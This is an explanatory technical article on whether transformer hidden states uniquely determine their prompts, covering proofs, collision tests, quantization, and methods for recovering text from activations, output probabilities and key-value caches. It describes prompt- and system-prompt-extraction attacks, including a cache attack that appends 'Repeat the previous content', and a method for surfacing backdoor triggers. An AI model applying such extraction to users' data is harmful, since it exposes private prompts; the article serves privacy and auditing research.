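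A gradient descent step on a transformer can collapse a region of parameter space to zero volume only where the determinant of the step's Jacobian, I − η∇²L, is zero. This determinant is again a real-analytic function of the parameters, and Nikolaou and colleagues found parameter values where it is not zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible, so parameters that had a density before the step still have one afterwards. The updated parameters therefore still avoid the collision set with probability 1, whichever examples the model trains on.

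The theorem doesn't limit how close the parameters can come to a collision. In the example with η = 0.1, repeated steps bring θ arbitrarily close to 0, but never exactly to 0.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the widely used Adam. He notes that it doesn't cover hard limits on the size of weights or gradients, or updates in low precision. All of these are common in practice.

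### From hidden states to output probabilities

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the argument to the model's next-token probabilities. To compute these, the model normalizes the last-token state, multiplies it by a matrix U to get the logits, and applies the softmax. Normalization and softmax both lose information, but all the steps are real-analytic, so again one setting that separates the prompts is enough.

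The construction starts from the setting that separates the hidden states of s and s′. It sets the first row of U to the normalized state for s, the second row to the normalized state for s′, and the other rows to zero. The first token in the vocabulary then has the highest logit after s, and the second has the highest after s′.

Their aim was to recover a system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of a model's input, from text that the model had generated under it. If s* is the true system prompt, the expected loss of any other prompt s on such text is

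L(s) = L(s*) + D(s*, s)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. This is zero only if the distributions are the same, so in theory only the true prompt reaches the lowest loss.

This assumes knowing the exact probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.500 under one prompt and 0.501 under another, telling the prompts apart takes on the order of a million samples. In experiments where the hidden prompt told the model to love a certain animal, the researchers' search method produced a prompt naming that animal in 18 of 20 runs. The recovered prompts resembled the original in meaning but did not match it word for word.

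### Exceptions

It is possible to build a transformer with collisions by hand. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. This can happen by accident when a developer adds two tokens to a vocabulary and gives both the average of the existing embeddings. The collision lasts until training moves the two embeddings apart. Nikolaou and colleagues also describe models in which two positions have the same position vector and the other weights suppress all other information about token order.

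The way a model encodes positions matters too. The proof assumes that each position has its own learned vector, as in GPT-2. Llama, Mistral and many other recent models instead use rotary embeddings, which affect how much attention a token receives but not the information it passes on.

Suppose such a model receives the prompts "a" and "a a", with nothing before them. All positions start with the same embedding, so attention averages identical vectors and gives the same result whatever its weights. The hidden states therefore remain identical in every layer, and the two prompts collide for all parameter values. Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows for this by stating that, for each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all parameter values, or almost all parameter values give every pair different hidden states. Starting every prompt with a special marker token, as Llama's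 software does by default, removes this example because the average then includes the marker, whose share depends on the length of the prompt.

A more general problem is that a computer can represent only finitely many parameter values, and a finite set has measure zero. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to any model stored on a real computer, and experiments are needed to check whether different prompts produce the same hidden state in such a model.

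### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of texts, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if all their corresponding numbers matched to within a relative error of about 10⁻⁵, and found none in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two last-token states for four of the models.

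| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The last-layer figure for Llama is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 1.274. Either value is far above 10⁻⁶, the threshold shown in the paper's charts.

The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were almost identical pieces of Python code, and most differed only in the number of line breaks at the end. A random sample contains few such near-duplicates, so most of the 5 billion pairs were easy to tell apart.

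In a second test, the researchers tried harder cases in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the 10 prompts whose last-token states were closest together, added each vocabulary token in turn to each prompt, and compared the results. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma, whose 262,144 tokens give about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only about 13 billion pairs across all 10 prompts.

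If these counts are right, the test compared only prompts that differ in their last token. This is the easier case in the proof, because the last token enters the last-token state directly, whereas a change near the start of a long prompt can affect that state only through attention.

Another experiment used prompts that all lead to the same next word. Each prompt was one of 10,000 passages of 50 tokens, followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the predicted next word was always "dog". The smallest distance between any two prompts' last-token states at the last layer was 3.5 for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama and 18.9 for Phi-4-mini. The last-token state therefore reflects earlier text even when that text doesn't change the predicted word.

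### How far apart the states are

The separation margin is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a given set. If the margin is m, the states remain distinct as long as the error in each is less than m/2. An error of exactly m/2 can move the two closest states to the point midway between them, which is how von Strauss proved that m/2 is the exact limit.

He measured the distances between hidden states in Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 film reviews and web texts as prompts. He found the distance from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbour and reported the 1st percentile of these distances, because the single smallest distance is sensitive to outliers. He found no two identical states in these models.

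Von Strauss also found that distances grew with depth, but the hidden states also become longer vectors in later layers. Multiplying every state by 10 would multiply all distances by 10 without making any pair easier to distinguish relative to the size of the states. When he divided the distances by the average length of the vectors, the scaled distances stayed roughly constant across layers. The growth in the table above may therefore be weak evidence that deeper layers separate prompts better. The raw distances still matter for errors of a fixed size, such as those from rounding to a fixed grid.

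He also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and tracked the same measure during training. It stayed near 0.2, with no trend up or down. This is some evidence that training doesn't push a model towards collisions, although it comes from one small model.

### Long prompts

For prompts of 16 to 512 tokens, von Strauss found that the separation between hidden states relative to vector length was fairly stable. He also divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, and this measure fell as prompts got longer. He took the drop as a sign that long prompts are harder to separate.

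Much of that fall may come from the division. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the measure divides the distance between their states by about 16 for short prompts and about 512 for long ones. Even if that distance didn't change, the measure would fall to about a thirtieth of its value.

Long prompts that differ only slightly are a better test of whether different prompts give different hidden states. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, there are different sequences whose last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Eventually the difference is too small for floating-point numbers to represent. The paper also reports measurements of this effect in Gemma 7B.

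In the example with the start marker, if attention is spread evenly, the marker receives 1/100 of it in a prompt of 100 tokens and 1/101 in a prompt of 101. When all the other tokens are identical to each other, the two averages differ only because the marker's weight changes by about 0.0001.

A model can't always avoid this by concentrating its attention on the token that matters. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that in a fixed transformer, the attention from position j to any one token is at most a constant divided by j. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the attention scores, so it can be large, in which case the limit may matter only for very long prompts.

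The injectivity proof avoids this limit by choosing a new parameter setting for each pair of prompts, but a trained model has to use the same parameters for all prompts. To put 99% of the attention on one token, the head in the second case needs a score of 11.5 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 16.1 for one of 100,000.

Short prompts can also have hidden states that are close together. *TIDE* (2026) compared sentences that differ in a single token, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama-type model. The average distance between their hidden states stayed small until the last few layers, and for sentences that differed in a number, it was small even in those layers. The states are still distinct, but a small error could be enough to mistake one for the other.

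### Rounding the weights or the activations

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which rounds them to a coarser grid. Rounding a model's weights has a different effect from rounding its activations.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by 0.37, so inputs of 3 and 4 give 1.11 and 1.48. Rounding the weight to 0.4 gives a slightly different model, but its outputs, 1.2 and 1.6, still separate the two inputs. If the weight stays at 0.37 but the outputs are rounded to whole numbers, both become 1.

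Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits and again found no collisions. The table shows the smallest last-layer distances.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.28 | 6.60 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.75 | 2.69 | 1.14 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.37 | 20.96 | 8.78 |

Quantizing to 8-bit weights more than doubled the smallest distance in all three models. The paper claims this for quantization in general, but with 4-bit weights the distance grew only 1.8-fold in Llama and 1.5-fold in Mistral. These distances are not adjusted for vector length, so the increase doesn't show that quantized models separate prompts better.

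von Strauss left the weights alone and rounded the stored hidden states. With 8 bits per number, he found no collisions. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deepest layers.

His method makes rounding errors rather large because it uses one grid per layer, wide enough for the largest number in any state. If that number is 150, a 4-bit grid has steps of 20, so every value between −10 and 10 rounds to 0, while an 8-bit grid has steps of about 1.2. He notes that a separate grid for each coordinate, or a range that leaves out the most extreme values, could reduce the distortion.

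The margin gives a simple safety test. Rounding moves each of a state's d numbers by at most half a step, so the whole state moves by at most √d/2 steps. No collisions can occur if this is less than m/2, which means that the step must be smaller than

m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so the step must be smaller than m/64. By von Strauss's estimates, 8-bit rounding met this condition in every layer, but 4-bit rounding failed it in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. This comparison is a useful check but not a guarantee, because he estimated m from the closest 1% of prompts instead of the closest pair.

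### More prompts than stored states

Ordinary 16-bit storage also makes collisions unavoidable once prompts are long enough. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough to encode about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Llama-3.1-8B has the same vocabulary, but its hidden states have twice as many numbers. Doubling the calculation for its last-token state gives:

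- 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits in the state
- log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits per token
- 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,860 tokens

Above a certain length, there are more possible prompts than possible last-token states, so some prompts must share a state. At 4,000 tokens, there are at least 2²³⁰⁰ times as many prompts as states. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so the great majority of its possible prompts are above that length.

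This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. It is also consistent with the tests, because two prompts picked from ordinary text are still extremely unlikely to collide. Most possible prompts are random strings of tokens. If realistic text carries about 4 bits of information per token, for example, two realistic prompts wouldn't have to collide, by this count, until they were about 16,000 tokens long.

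This count refutes the claim that a stored last-token state identifies every prompt the model can accept. The true limit is probably lower than 3,860 tokens, since a model is unlikely to use every possible combination of bits. The count doesn't show which prompts collide or guarantee that shorter prompts don't.

The limit applies only to a single hidden state. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, consider the states at all positions together. They show that a transformer can distinguish at most

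(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

inputs of length m, where r limits the size of the numbers and ε is the precision. This bound grows with the length of the prompt. Every additional token brings another 65,536 bits of storage in Llama-3.1-8B and needs only 17 of them. SipIt, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues developed for recovering prompts, uses the states at all positions.

Nikolaou and colleagues say that extending their result to vision and music transformers is an open problem. Digital pictures also form a finite set, so that part of the argument might carry over. But a single stored hidden state, like a classifier's scores, holds far fewer bits than a picture. In a common size of vision transformer, the state has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 12,288 bits, about a hundredth of the size of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Even if the theorem holds for such a model in exact arithmetic, huge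 numbers of pictures must share the same stored state.

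## Recovering a prompt from a transformer's hidden states

If different prompts give different hidden states, each state in principle identifies its prompt, but there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, avoids this search by recovering the prompt one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states that one layer computed at every position of the prompt.

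### Matching one token at a time

Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the first one depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens one at a time until it finds the one that reproduces the observed first state. It then keeps this token as the start of the prompt and searches for the second token in the same way.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, with embeddings 1, 2 and 4, and each hidden state is the current token's embedding plus half of the previous state. The prompt "c a b" then gives the states 4, 3 and 3.5. Someone who has only these states and the model can recover the prompt by comparing them with the candidates:

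| Position | Tokens found so far | State if a | State if b | State if c | Observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4, so c |
| 2 | c | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3, so a |
| 3 | c a | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5, so b |

The order matters because the same state can correspond to different tokens at different positions. For example, a state of 4 corresponds to c at the first position, but to b at the second position when the first token is c.

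In this example, the separation margin between the candidates is 1 at every position. If an error changes the second state from 3 to 3.3, the nearest candidate is still a, but an error of 0.6 changes the state to 3.6, which is nearer to b. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt recovers the exact prompt if the error at each position is less than half the margin there.

SipIt accepts the first candidate whose state lies within a set tolerance of the observed one. The tolerance must be at least as large as the error and less than half the margin, so that only the right token can pass. Since nobody knows the margin in advance, Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token passes, or choosing the tolerance from other hidden states of the same layer.

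A tolerance of zero rarely works in practice. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, point out that graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Rounding then makes the results differ slightly, even for the same prompt and model.

### How gradients shorten the search

At worst, SipIt tests the whole vocabulary at each position, so the number of tests is the prompt length times the vocabulary size, or about a million for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt. Testing tokens in random order takes about half as many on average.

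SipIt uses gradients to test likely tokens first. A transformer normally looks up a token's embedding, but one can feed it any other vector e of the same size instead. Let F(e) be the hidden state that results and h the observed state. SipIt computes the gradient of

½ ‖F(e) − h‖²

with respect to e and moves e in the direction that reduces the mismatch. It then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to e, and repeats both steps until a token passes.

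In the example, h = 3 at the second position. If SipIt starts with e = 4, the embedding of c, the predicted state is 6, which is 3 too high, so the gradient is 3. A step of size 0.9 moves e to 4 − 0.9 · 3 = 1.3. The nearest embedding is that of a, and a passes the test, so SipIt does not need to try b.

The gradients affect only the order in which the search tests candidate tokens. Unhelpful gradients make the search take longer, but it still reaches the right token.

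### Results

Nikolaou and colleagues first tested SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small. Ninety were meaningful sentences and ten were random tokens. SipIt recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing candidates in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. A third method, HardPrompts, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none of the prompts. This last comparison is weak because HardPrompts was designed for models that combine images and text, and it looks for prompts with a similar effect rather than the original wording.

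Further tests covered longer prompts and larger models. SipIt recovered all of these prompts exactly too.

| Model | Prompts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 tokens, from its training data | 146 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 100 tokens, from Wikipedia | 129 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 100 random tokens | 107 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 10 tokens | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 10 tokens | 549 seconds |

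SipIt tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token in both larger models, or roughly 60 candidates in Mistral and 270 in Llama. Llama's vocabulary is four times as large, which explains most of the difference in time. Layer depth had little effect.

Nikolaou and colleagues present the 4-bit experiment as a test of robustness to noise. It tests that only if the observed states came from the 4-bit model and the candidate states came from the original model. If the 4-bit model computed both, the rounded weights caused no mismatch between them.

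Thomas and colleagues published a similar token-by-token method earlier in 2025. They tested candidate tokens in order of the probability a language model assigned to each as the next token, so they needed only about 100 tests per token. They evaluated the method on six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. It perfectly recovered every prompt in Gemma and at least 99.7% of prompts in each layer of Llama.

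A 50-token prompt typically took them about 2 minutes, or 2.4 seconds per token, while SipIt needed about 55 seconds per token for the 4-bit Llama. The hardware and software differed, but next-word prediction seems to order candidates efficiently in ordinary text. It should help much less with random strings, which SipIt recovered faster than ordinary sentences.

The few errors that Thomas and colleagues found came mainly from unexpected line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words. In these cases, the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's hidden state was close enough to the target to pass. Testing the whole vocabulary and taking the closest match would have avoided these errors but taken longer. SipIt mainly adds a proof that no wrong token can pass if the tolerance is small enough.

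### A continuous search that reveals its own errors

SipIt alternates between a continuous vector and real tokens. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) instead adjust the vector for up to a fixed number of steps before considering any tokens. They then test the tokens whose embeddings are nearest the vector, up to a fixed number, and keep the first that reproduces the observed state. If none does, they keep the nearest one.

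Słowikowski and Majewski tested this on the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small, with 10-token prompts from web pages. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps probably contributed about as much, since the rate was about 84% in a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates.

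SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in a shared test set at 0.65 seconds per token. On the same prompts, the continuous search recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token, or 96% at 30.6 seconds per token with the more thorough settings.

The continuous search has the advantage that its failures are easy to study. Słowikowski and Majewski run each chosen token through the model and measure how far its state is from the observed one. If the whole prompt is right, the sum of the squared distances stays around 10⁻¹¹. At the first wrong token the sum jumps, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. An auditor can therefore tell whether and where a recovery failed without having the original text.

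The example with three tokens shows why. If the search wrongly chooses b at the second position, its state is 4 instead of 3. The mistake also affects the third position, where the candidate states become 3, 4 and 6, and none matches the observed 3.5. SipIt makes the same comparison when it decides whether to accept a token, so it would also find no match. In both methods, less precise stored states make a mistake harder to detect, because rounding the states to a coarse grid leaves a sizeable error even for the right token.

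Most of the wrong tokens were common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small remaining error in the vector can make the wrong token the closest match. The search was more reliable for names, numbers and technical terms, whose embeddings are further apart, so the most sensitive parts of a prompt may also be the easiest to recover.

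The counts alone are weaker evidence than they appear. Common words would top a list of errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. The 542 wrong tokens also came from only about 150 failed prompts, more than three per prompt, so many probably resulted from an earlier mistake.

### When only the last-token state is available

None of these methods works from the last token's hidden state alone, because each needs the state at a position to check the token there. Without the earlier states, one would have to test whole prompts, and GPT-2 has 2.5 billion possible prompts of two tokens.

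The earlier states also make recovery more reliable. In the three-token example, the prompts "c a b", "b b b" and "b c a" all end in the state 3.5, but their full lists of states are (4, 3, 3.5), (2, 3, 3.5) and (2, 5, 3.5). With randomly drawn embeddings, different prompts would almost surely end in different states, but those states could still be so close that a small error would cause one prompt to be mistaken for another.

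Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient exact method for this case to future work. Researchers have since made progress with trained decoders, but these give only approximate text. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert a last-token state into inputs for a language model, which then writes out the text. It recovered 46% to 64% of the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages, depending on which model produced the state. Longer passages gave worse results, although the topic usually remained recognizable. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a similar decoder, trained on 2.68 million prompts, that aims to recover the meaning of prompts given to Llama 3.2 1B.

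Such decoders can fill gaps with plausible but made-up details, as image decoders do. For example, a decoder given the hidden state for a sentence about an awards ceremony may name the wrong host or date. To reduce such errors, Zhao, He and colleagues generated several reconstructions of each text and trained the decoder toward those that let another model answer questions about the original (*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, 2026). On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 62% for questions about details and from 42% to 59% for questions about general meaning.

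These gains may be somewhat inflated because the same model judged the answers in both training and testing. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. In 28% of them, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% before this training.

### Working from output probabilities

People outside a company that runs a language model usually can't see its hidden states, but they can sometimes get the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) that these probabilities contain much more information about the prompt than the predicted word does. When they replaced one word in a text with a synonym, the change soon stopped affecting the most likely next tokens as the text continued, but many small probabilities still differed in their exact digits.

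"Language Model Inversion" describes an inverter, a language model with 222 million parameters trained on 2.33 million instructions to predict a prompt from the full list of next-token probabilities. For Llama-2 7B, the inverter recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly. Its token F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the recovered tokens overlap with the original ones, was 78. Near misses can still change the meaning. In one example, only one of the two prompts, original or recovered, prohibited an assistant from giving medical or legal advice.

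Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from many successive steps of the model's answer, because some parts of a prompt affect the answer only later. To keep the amount of data manageable, they compressed each list of probabilities without losing information. If h is the final hidden state and w_i the weights for token i, then for any two tokens i and j

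log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

The softmax adds the same constant to every log-probability, so subtracting one log-probability from another removes it. Each difference gives one linear equation for h. If h has 4,096 numbers, 4,097 probabilities are enough to determine it, even when the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, provided the 4,096 equations they give are independent.

Someone who knows the weights can solve these equations for h, up to rounding. That still isn't enough for SipIt, because a service normally gives probabilities only for the tokens it generates. Those probabilities give the final states from the end of the prompt onwards, but not at earlier positions.

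The new inverter recovered far more prompts than earlier methods, but its success depended heavily on the prompts and the model:

| Model and prompts | Best earlier inverter | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, general instructions | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, questions from human testers | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, general instructions | not tested | 32.6% |
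| Llama 3 Instruct, code | not tested | 21.6% |

Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 is harder to invert because its safety and instruction training was more thorough. The Llama 3 inverter also used only 32 steps of the answer instead of 64, but this explains only part of the gap, since the Llama 2 Chat inverter still scored 45.4% on general instructions with 32 steps.

*PTP* (2026) describes an inverter that needs only the text of the answer. The inverter learns to generate text backwards, predicting each token from those that follow it. Its stated goal is to find a prompt that could have produced the answer, which is easier than finding the actual prompt because a short answer such as "Yes" fits many questions.

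An inverter of this kind can be useful without access to the model's weights, but it can't verify the prompt it recovers, so even a fluent prompt may be partly guessed. With SipIt, a match to the hidden state at every position is strong evidence that the recovered text is right.

### Uses in auditing

An auditor who already has the supposed prompt can check it without inversion by running the model on it once and comparing the resulting states with the stored ones. If the states differ, the first position where they differ is normally the first token that doesn't match. SipIt can then recover the actual prompt from that position onward, because the earlier tokens are already known.

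Inversion therefore helps only when the text is missing or wrong. This could happen if an operator deleted its text logs but kept the activations, or if someone altered a log and it needs to be corrected. Such cases are probably uncommon, because activations take up much more space than text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state is nearly 4,000 times as large as its token.

The auditor also needs the exact version of the model that produced the states. If the operator has retrained it since, even the right prompt may give different states. A perfect match shows only that the recovered prompt produces the states, not that a user sent it. Anyone with the model can compute hidden states for an invented prompt, so the auditor needs separate evidence of where the stored states came from.

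An auditor may want to understand a direction in the space of hidden states that didn't come from any one prompt, for example because someone may have fine-tuned the model to behave differently when it sees a secret trigger. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts whose hidden states point in a given direction. One can check each text by running it through the original model and measuring the cosine similarity between its hidden states and that direction. On states from held-out texts, the average similarity was 0.80 for a single attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64.

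The researchers tested this method on small changes to a model's weights that made it produce particular words after a trigger. Each change detected the trigger from one direction in the hidden states. When the trigger was an ordinary word such as "violin", 35% of the texts generated from that direction and its opposite named the trigger. The figure was 69% when they used whichever of the two worked better, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The method never found triggers that were three-digit codes. It can suggest what a hidden mechanism responds to, but failing to find a trigger doesn't show that there isn't one.

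### Stored hidden states as stored text

The same methods are a privacy risk. Some systems run the first layers of a model on a user's device and send only the hidden states to a server, on the assumption that nobody can read them. If the server has the weights and receives the states for every token, it can recover the text. Sending the states from a later layer instead doesn't prevent this. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3, with a token F1 of 86.88. Thomas and colleagues recovered prompts almost perfectly from three systems that shuffle the hidden states before revealing them.

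Language models also routinely store information about earlier tokens in a key-value cache so they don't have to recompute it for each new token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) demonstrates three ways to recover the user's text from this cache. An attacker can calculate backwards with the model's weight matrices, or test candidate inputs until one produces a matching cache, much as SipIt does. An attacker can also load the cache into the model and add an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content". The paper also proposes a defence that scrambles the cache with a reversible matrix operation. According to *LLMs in Cloud*, this defence reduced the reconstructions to random noise with almost no loss of accuracy.

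Even a small part of a stored state can reveal private information. Some newer models, such as Granite, summarize earlier text in a recurrent state of fixed size. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an experiment that used a random 0.15% of the numbers in Granite's state to predict a private condition mentioned in the conversation. The predictions were right 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing.

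Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states are "the prompt in disguise" and that data protection law should treat them as such. They contrast their result with a 2024 opinion by the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, who argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. That opinion concerns what a model retains from its training data, whereas hidden states come from the text a user has just entered, which SipIt can recover word for word. On this view, an operator that deletes a user's prompt but keeps its hidden states has not deleted the user's data.

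The argument is strongest when an operator keeps the states for every token and has the weights, as the company running a model usually does. It is less clear for a single last-token state, because nobody has shown how to recover the exact prompt from one efficiently. But a partial reconstruction can contain a name or a diagnosis, so the lack of an exact method is not a good reason to treat such states as anonymous.

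## What recovering the input does and does not explain

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses" of language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as its language, from a hidden state. If different prompts always give different states, missing information can't be the reason a probe fails.

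In exact arithmetic, a transformer's hidden state determines its prompt. The theorem that establishes this also holds for a transformer with random weights, so injectivity can't be used to show what a model has learned in training. Anything that can be worked out from the prompt can in principle be worked out from the state, including whether the prompt has a prime number of letters. We therefore can't infer that a model relies on a property just because its state contains it.

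### Information that is present but out of reach

Take again the toy model whose last-token state is the second token's embedding plus half of the first's. Its four prompts have these states:

| Prompt | State | Second token is b | Tokens are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.465 | no | yes |
| b a | 0.93 | no | no |
| a b | 1.395 | yes | no |
| b b | 1.86 | yes | yes |

The simplest probe compares the state with a single threshold. A threshold of 1.2 identifies the second token every time. No single threshold can separate prompts with two identical tokens from the rest, because those prompts produce the lowest and highest states. The best threshold classifies three of the four prompts correctly.

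A probe with two thresholds would get all four right, but it would then be computing part of the property itself. If the model's remaining layers can apply only one threshold, they can't use this information, although it is present. The simple probe's failure therefore shows that this property isn't available in a simple form, which injectivity doesn't show.

### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

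A probe can also succeed on information that the network never uses, so many researchers prefer tests that change activations. Causal abstraction is a framework for such tests. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be following, change an intermediate value in it, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

Suppose a network receives four colours. It should answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: both match, or neither does. A possible algorithm first computes L, which is true if the first two colours match, then R, which is true if the last two match, and answers "yes" if L and R are equal. An interchange intervention tests this algorithm as follows:

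1. Run the network on a base input, such as red, red, blue, green. Here L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a second input, such as red, blue, green, green, for which L is false.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base input's L with the second input's. Now L and R are both false, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. In the network, copy the part of the activation thought to hold L from the second run into the first, and let the remaining layers finish.

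If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should also change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The value L may not be stored in particular entries of the activation. Researchers therefore train an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts the activation into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates, apply φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation, and continue the run. Training adjusts φ to raise the accuracy and leaves the network's weights fixed. Most studies have allowed only linear maps.

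### How an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer is injective on those inputs.
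- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's intermediate values in the right order.

The map can do this by working like a lookup table. Because no two inputs share an activation, φ can identify the input from the activation, compute L itself, write the result into the first coordinate and encode the whole input in the others. If a test changes the first coordinate, the new combination matches no real input, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activation that makes the network give the required answer. If the test leaves the coordinate unchanged, φ⁻¹ returns the original activation, and the network answers correctly because it solves the task.

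This construction does not depend on how the network reaches its answers. Injectivity is one of the conditions under which this form of causal analysis becomes uninformative.

### Perfect scores for untrained models

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They used RevNets, the reversible networks built from additive coupling layers, for their non-linear maps. They first tested a small network on the pair-matching task, with lists of four numbers instead of colours. Linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held L and R. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex map also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

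Sutter and colleagues then tested a proposed algorithm for indirect object identification on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one example, a model reads a text that mentions two friends, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses that order to choose the name.

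The non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the solution. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a network that solves the task. Each swap brings in coordinates from a different sentence, so the inverse map can produce an activation that leads to the right name.

Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. A RevNet with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. A transformer is injective at every one of these steps, so the relevant information was always present, and training made it easier for a simple function to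 extract.

On the pair-matching task, all the maps scored only about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item unchanged, apparently because the RevNet wasn't powerful enough. Accuracy on indirect object identification was also low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data.

### Restricting the alignment map

One response is to allow only linear maps. This prevents the lookup-table construction, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings, which a linear map could miss. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may compute part of the solution itself.

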